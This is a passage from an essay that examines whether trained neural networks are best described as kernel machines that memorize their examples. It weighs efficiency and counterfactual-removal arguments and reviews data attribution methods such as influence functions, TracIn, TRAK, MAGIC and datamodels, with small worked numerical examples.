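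Other estimates are mostly lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter for its family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning a larger model, and reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter for one model. The figure depends on the task and the training, but at any of these rates a model could store only a small part of a large training set.

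Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorize until they reach their capacity. When the data exceeds that capacity, they memorize individual texts less and rely more on general patterns. The compression measure distinguishes these two cases, which Domingos's formula alone cannot do.

In the adapter experiments, training on the largest set of random sequences gave zero memorized bits for several models. Each sequence contained 704 bits of information, and none of these adapters brought any of its training sequences below that length. The adapters still learned the overall statistics of random tokens, since for one model the average length of unseen random sequences fell from 1,068 bits to about 840. The zero is partly due to short training and to a measure that excludes partly learned sequences. Even so, a sum over examples would assign a contribution to every training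 sequence, though none of them counted as memorized.

### Differences of degree

The efficiency reply gives no obvious threshold at which a description becomes trivial. Describing three-bit parity with four Gaussians is hardly worse than describing it with a program, and describing 30-bit parity with 537 million is much worse, but no number in between marks the change. Results about growth rates don't supply a threshold either, because they concern families of ever larger problems, and a trained model is a single finite object. Aaronson faces the same difficulty with chess, since perfect play on an ordinary board takes a fixed, though enormous, number of steps. He answers that growth rates are usually a good guide in practice.

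Block makes a related point against a proposal to define intelligence partly by efficiency, which requires an intelligent system to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a clever enough lookup table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human brains may only postpone it too. Anyone who limits the resources a kernel description can use faces a similar choice between accepting large tables and excluding real systems.

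The defender can reply that informativeness also comes in degrees, so it is enough to show that one description takes far fewer resources than another, and a factor of 100,000 is hard to dismiss. But this reply works only when the more efficient description takes less of every resource. Saving the parameters takes 200 terabytes and hundreds of thousands of runs per query, while retraining takes 40 gigabytes and a full training run. Which is more efficient depends on the relative value of storage and time.

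Efficiency may also favour several descriptions at once. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to decide which has found the real pattern. McAllister, a philosopher of science, observes that any data set contains many patterns and asks how to tell which are evidence of something in the world. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's case for treating simple models as compressed data. Even if a kernel description passed the efficiency test, a description in terms of features might pass it too.

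### Cost as evidence about the running system

A description can be true even if it takes more storage or computation than the thing it describes. Domingos's integrated formula holds in the limit of small steps however much storage it takes, just as a list of every particle in a laptop correctly describes the laptop. Block similarly answers the objection that his machine could never exist by saying that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Descriptions that are easier to compute with can also be false. Dennett points out that scientists often use models they know are oversimplified because the exact calculation would take too long.

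The amount of computation a kernel equation requires therefore cannot decide whether the equation is correct. This amount is more useful as evidence about what a system does when it runs, because a system cannot carry out a calculation that needs more memory or time than it has. The philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn considered evidence about relative complexity the main kind of evidence for computational theories of the mind. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence counts only if kinds of mental state correspond to kinds of physical state. That correspondence is controversial for minds but less of a problem for a trained network, because engineers can measure its memory and count its operations.

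A model that answers from 2 gigabytes of parameters in a single run does not compare the query with 20 billion stored gradients one by one, so the most literal version of the memory view is wrong. This argument doesn't rule out Domingos's version, in which the parameters match the query against all the examples at once, because that matching is the same calculation as running the network and takes the same amount of compute.

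## The reply from counterfactuals: what happens when an example is removed

Defenders can also reply that a sum over examples is informative when the model's output depends on those examples in the way the sum describes. If an example accounts for part of the output, retraining without it should change the output, and the sum should predict by how much. Chalmers required a mapping to hold for transitions that never occurred. This reply sets a similar condition, because the sum has to be right about a model that nobody has trained yet.

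The contrived constructions do badly on this test. The product kernel f(x)f(x′) reproduces a network from one stored example, and almost any other example would work as well, so it implies that deleting training examples changes nothing as long as a suitable one remains. This is false for most networks. A kernel rebuilt after retraining would reproduce the change but would not have predicted it. The construction with query-dependent coefficients assigns f(x)/n to each of n examples, which implies that they all matter equally.

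### Terms and effects

Even in an ordinary kernel machine, an example's term in the sum is not the effect of removing the example. In the two-example fit, the coefficients were 1.333 and −0.667. For a query with similarity 0.8 to the first example and 0.6 to the second, the prediction is 1.333 × 0.8 − 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.667. One can then either delete an example's term or refit the machine without that example.

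| Example removed | Its term | Output with the term struck out | Output after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (label 1) | 1.067 | −0.400 | 0 |
| Second (label 0) | −0.400 | 1.067 | 0.800 |

Deleting the second example's term of −0.4 from the sum would raise the prediction by 0.4. Refitting without that example raises it by only 0.133, because the first example's coefficient also falls from 1.333 to 1.

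For an exact fit with a fixed kernel, an example's correct effect is its coefficient times the part of its similarity to the query that the other examples don't already account for. The second example's similarity to the query is 0.6. The first accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of this, where 0.5 is the similarity between the two examples and 0.8 is the first's similarity to the query. This leaves 0.2, so the second's effect is −0.667 × 0.2 = −0.133. The rule works because the machines fitted with and without an example have the same outputs at all the other examples. A machine with a fixed kernel can therefore pass the removal test, but only if the calculation includes the similarities between the stored examples.

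### When removal changes the training path

Domingos's formula has the same problem, as the model f(x) = wx shows. After training on (1, 2) and (2, 4), the model's output for the query 100 was 200, and the formula's terms were 40 for the first example and 160 for the second. If we train without the second example, w still ends at 2 and the output is still 200, but the first example's term rises to 200. Removing only the first example doesn't change the output either. Removing both leaves w at 0, so the output falls to 0.

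The tangent kernel is constant in this model, but in most networks it changes during training, so removing one example can alter the similarity between the query and the remaining examples. This can happen in the model f(x) = w²x, which has tangent kernel 4w²xx′. If w starts at 1, training on the conflicting examples (1, 1) and (1, 9) raises w² to 5, so the similarity between two inputs of 1 grows from 4 to 20. Without (1, 9), the model fits its only example from the start, so w never changes and the similarity stays at 4.

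Bell and colleagues' formula is exact for real training steps, but it uses gradients from the path the parameters actually took, so it doesn't provide the path they would have taken without some example. Researchers have developed separate methods, called data attribution, to predict what happens when an example is removed.

### Influence functions and TracIn

Influence functions come from statistics. Multiply each example's loss by a weight that is normally 1, and calculate how fast the trained model's output changes as one weight changes. Removing the example means lowering its weight to 0, so the rate of change gives an estimate of the effect. For a model at the minimum of its total training loss, removing example i changes the output f(x) by about

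∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Since ∇ℓᵢ equals the loss derivative times ∇f(xᵢ), this is closely related to a term in Domingos's sum. It replaces the tangent kernel with a version that H adjusts for the other examples, and it uses only the end of training.

The influence function's estimate is a straight-line approximation. Suppose a model gives the same answer to every query, and training sets that answer to the mean of n labels. Removing a label y changes the mean by (mean − y)/(n − 1), but the influence function gives (mean − y)/n. The estimate is 1 percent too small with 100 examples and half the correct size with two. For the model f(x) = wx, the influence function gives 0 for each of the two examples, because the loss on each is already at its minimum.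 That is correct for removing either one alone, but adding the estimates also gives 0 for removing both, when the true change is 200.

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the practical method closest to Domingos's formula. It saves a model at several checkpoints during training, multiplies the query's gradient by the training example's gradient at each checkpoint, and adds the products. If it saved a checkpoint at every tiny step and used the gradient of the query's output, the sums would be the terms 40 and 160 in the example above. TracIn therefore measures how training on an example moved the output during the actual run, which may differ from the effect of leaving the example out.

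### The linear datamodeling score

To compare such methods, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define the linear datamodeling score. For a given query, it takes four steps to compute:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the method's scores for the examples in that subset.
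4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the true outputs.

The rank correlation is 1 if the predictions put the models in the correct order and about 0 if they order the models no better than chance. Researchers average the correlation over many queries. Between 100 and 500 retrained models are usually enough for a stable figure.

The score is limited in two ways. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so they can all be ten times too large and still score 1. The subsets are also random, so they rarely leave out many closely related examples together.

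### Results for language models

The highest scores come from Ilyas and Engstrom's (2025) method, MAGIC. It works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate the influence function, which is the exact rate at which the final output changes with each example's weight. It doesn't use the formula above, which assumes that training reached a minimum.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on a 92-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned the model on 2,048 passages of children's stories and used MAGIC to predict its next-word loss on new passages. When checked against 300 retrained models, MAGIC's predictions scored 0.995 with 1 percent of the fine-tuning passages removed and 0.996 with 5 percent removed. These figures cover only the fine-tuning data, because every run started from the same pretrained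 model.

MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for every query. Chen and colleagues also developed a method that shares passes among queries. When they removed 1 percent of the passages, this method scored 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100 passes for 500 queries. Sharing passes takes less computation but makes the predictions much less accurate.

For large language models, hundreds of retraining runs take too much compute. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, studied models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They compressed each example's gradient, which takes 62.4 gigabytes in the largest model, to between a few kilobytes and several megabytes. They checked their results against EK-FAC, an influence function method that simplifies H layer by layer. On the small model GPT-2, where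 retraining was feasible, methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC tended to have higher linear datamodeling scores. This gives some support for the comparison with EK-FAC, but at the larger sizes nobody checked the predictions against a model trained without the examples.

A different difficulty arises when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model with about 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function returns. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it, so they checked whether attribution methods ranked those documents highest. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK found fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 percent. The other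 gradient methods, including TracIn, never found more than 35 percent. A simple keyword search did well because each function had a distinctive name.

The loss function was part of the cause. With the usual loss, a word's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. A word the model predicts with 99 percent confidence therefore keeps only a hundredth of its gradient, even if it states the fact in question. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. With these changes, several methods gave nearly perfect results on the made-up functions.

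On another set of facts, they deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Changing the loss increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC. So the better scores identified documents the model's answers depended on.

Finding the documents that state a fact doesn't tell us what would happen if one of them were removed. If 50 documents state the fact, deleting one may hardly matter, just as deleting one example didn't matter for f(x) = wx. An accurate estimate of each document's separate effect could therefore be close to zero for all 50. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that similar wording is not the same as influence, and treats full retraining as the true measure of influence.

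### Earlier results: MAGIC, TRAK and datamodels

In the original experiments on MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training data. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The scores fell as they removed more data, as expected from a straight-line approximation.

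Two conditions make this accuracy possible. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so Ilyas and Engstrom kept the random starting point and the order of the data fixed. MAGIC therefore predicts how one particular model would have turned out, not the average over such models. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights given to the examples, and standard procedures often don't meet this condition. One remedy is to treat the first few hundred steps as pretraining, but the method then misses the effects of the data used in those steps.

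TRAK bears most directly on the kernel description, because it predicts the effect of removing examples by approximating the trained network as a kernel machine with a tangent kernel. It shortens the gradients by random projection to save storage, then applies a known formula for removing an example from logistic regression, a simple classifier. Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted about as well as methods that retrain thousands of models, while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. It took about as long as TracIn and predicted much better.

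TRAK's weaker results in the MAGIC experiments partly reflect a harder task, since earlier methods aimed to predict average behaviour over many training runs. The results also fit the evidence that kernels change during training, since TRAK treats the kernel as fixed while MAGIC follows the changes through every step.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that takes the list of training images a classifier saw and predicts how strongly the classifier favours the correct answer. The formula has one weight per training image and ignores what the images show. It uses neither kernels nor gradients. On new random halves, its predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average results of training.

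The weights could also be used to find the training images that mattered most. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen this way, or 0.4 percent of the data, made the retrained classifiers wrong. The images with the largest positive weights tended to look like the test image and belong to the same class. This is some of the best evidence for the memory view, since it shows that many answers depend on a few similar examples. But a network that learned an unusual feature from those images would also depend on them, even if it retained nothing else about them.

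### Removing related examples

Most of these methods predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the effects of removing each one. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this ignores interactions between examples. These interactions matter most when the examples are alike, as they usually are when someone asks whether a model's output depends on one author's writing.

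Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, tested such a case with a very small language model trained on a list of names. He measured its loss on the name "max" after deleting all 18 names that contain an "x". The straight-line prediction was inaccurate, and predicting the loss well required higher-order terms, which allow for interactions. He also proved that a method using such terms can make the error as small as desired, given enough computation, if training is stable in a precise sense. His experiments support this stability assumption only for the very small model.

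### What accurate prediction supports

These results make an example-based description testable. A researcher can predict how a model's loss will change without certain passages, then retrain the model without them and find that the prediction was wrong. The product kernel can't provide such predictions until the network has been retrained.

However, the support doesn't extend to every part of the kernel description. MAGIC's scores are rates of change through a training run, and they exist for any training procedure that is smooth enough, whether or not anyone writes the model as a kernel machine. The accurate predictions come from these influence scores. Domingos's terms are different quantities, and for f(x) = wx they were 40 and 160 even though the separate effects were both 0.

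Removal effects can also distinguish models that the formula describes in the same way, such as f(x) = wx and the lookup table with a separate parameter for each input. After training on (1, 2) and (2, 4), both output 4 for the input 2. When trained without (2, 4), the lookup table outputs 0 for that input, while the linear model still outputs 4 because it learns w = 2 from (1, 2) alone. A strong effect from removing a single example is therefore some evidence of memorization.

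If removing one example has little effect, that is poor evidence against memorization, because the training data may contain the same item many times. A lookup table trained on 50 copies of (2, 4) would still answer 4 after losing one of them. To distinguish it from the doubling model, one would have to remove all the copies. The doubling model would still answer 4 as long as (1, 2) remained.

### Dependence in training and retrieval at run time

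The removal test concerns how training produced a model, but the memory view is usually a claim about what the model does when it answers. *GUDA* (2026), which applies the test to image generators, defines "counterfactual" as a comparison between a model trained with a group of examples and one trained without it. Both models are already trained when they are compared, and neither has to retrieve any examples to produce its output.

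The two-example fit separates these kinds of dependence. A program that keeps both examples and adds up their terms returns 0.667. If it loses the second example while running, it returns 1.067. If it had been trained without that example, it would return 0.8. The change to 1.067 shows that the program retrieves the example at run time, and the change to 0.8 shows that training depended on it. A neural network depends on its examples only through training. Deleting the training set afterward changes none of the network's answers, although retraining without a few of the examples might change many of them.

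In some systems the two kinds of dependence coincide. A kernel smoother, which averages stored labels, would return 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.571 for the same query. Removing the second example changes the output to 1, whether we remove it before the program starts or while it is running.

*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) sets out conditions under which removing part of an image generator can give exactly the model that developers would have had without that part's source. Developers train separate parts on separate sources and then combine them. This fails if they also train the rule for combining the parts on all the sources, because a deleted source then still affects the rule. The path kernel has the same defect, because removing an example's term leaves its effect on the kernel, and so on every other term.

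### Can a memory be distributed?

A defender can answer that a memory need not keep its contents in separate places. Domingos takes this view when he describes the parameters as a superposition of the examples, and he notes that some researchers think human vision also relies on superposition. Most people would accept that someone remembers a face even though no single brain cell holds it. On this view, the removal results show that information from the examples reached the parameters and still affects the answers.

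This is a fair reply to anyone who requires a memory to have separate entries, but it makes "memory" very broad. If a memory is any information from an example that affects later answers, then everything anyone learns from examples is a memory, including the rule for addition. The memory view would then be true of language models, but it would no longer conflict with the claim that they learn rules, which people who call them memorizers usually deny.

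A narrower definition would also require the parameters to retain something specific about the example. Radio communication, which Domingos gives as another case where superposition is useful, meets this condition because a receiver can pick out one station from the combined signal. The parameter w = 2 doesn't meet it. Different training sets lead to the same value, so nobody could work out from it which examples the model had seen.
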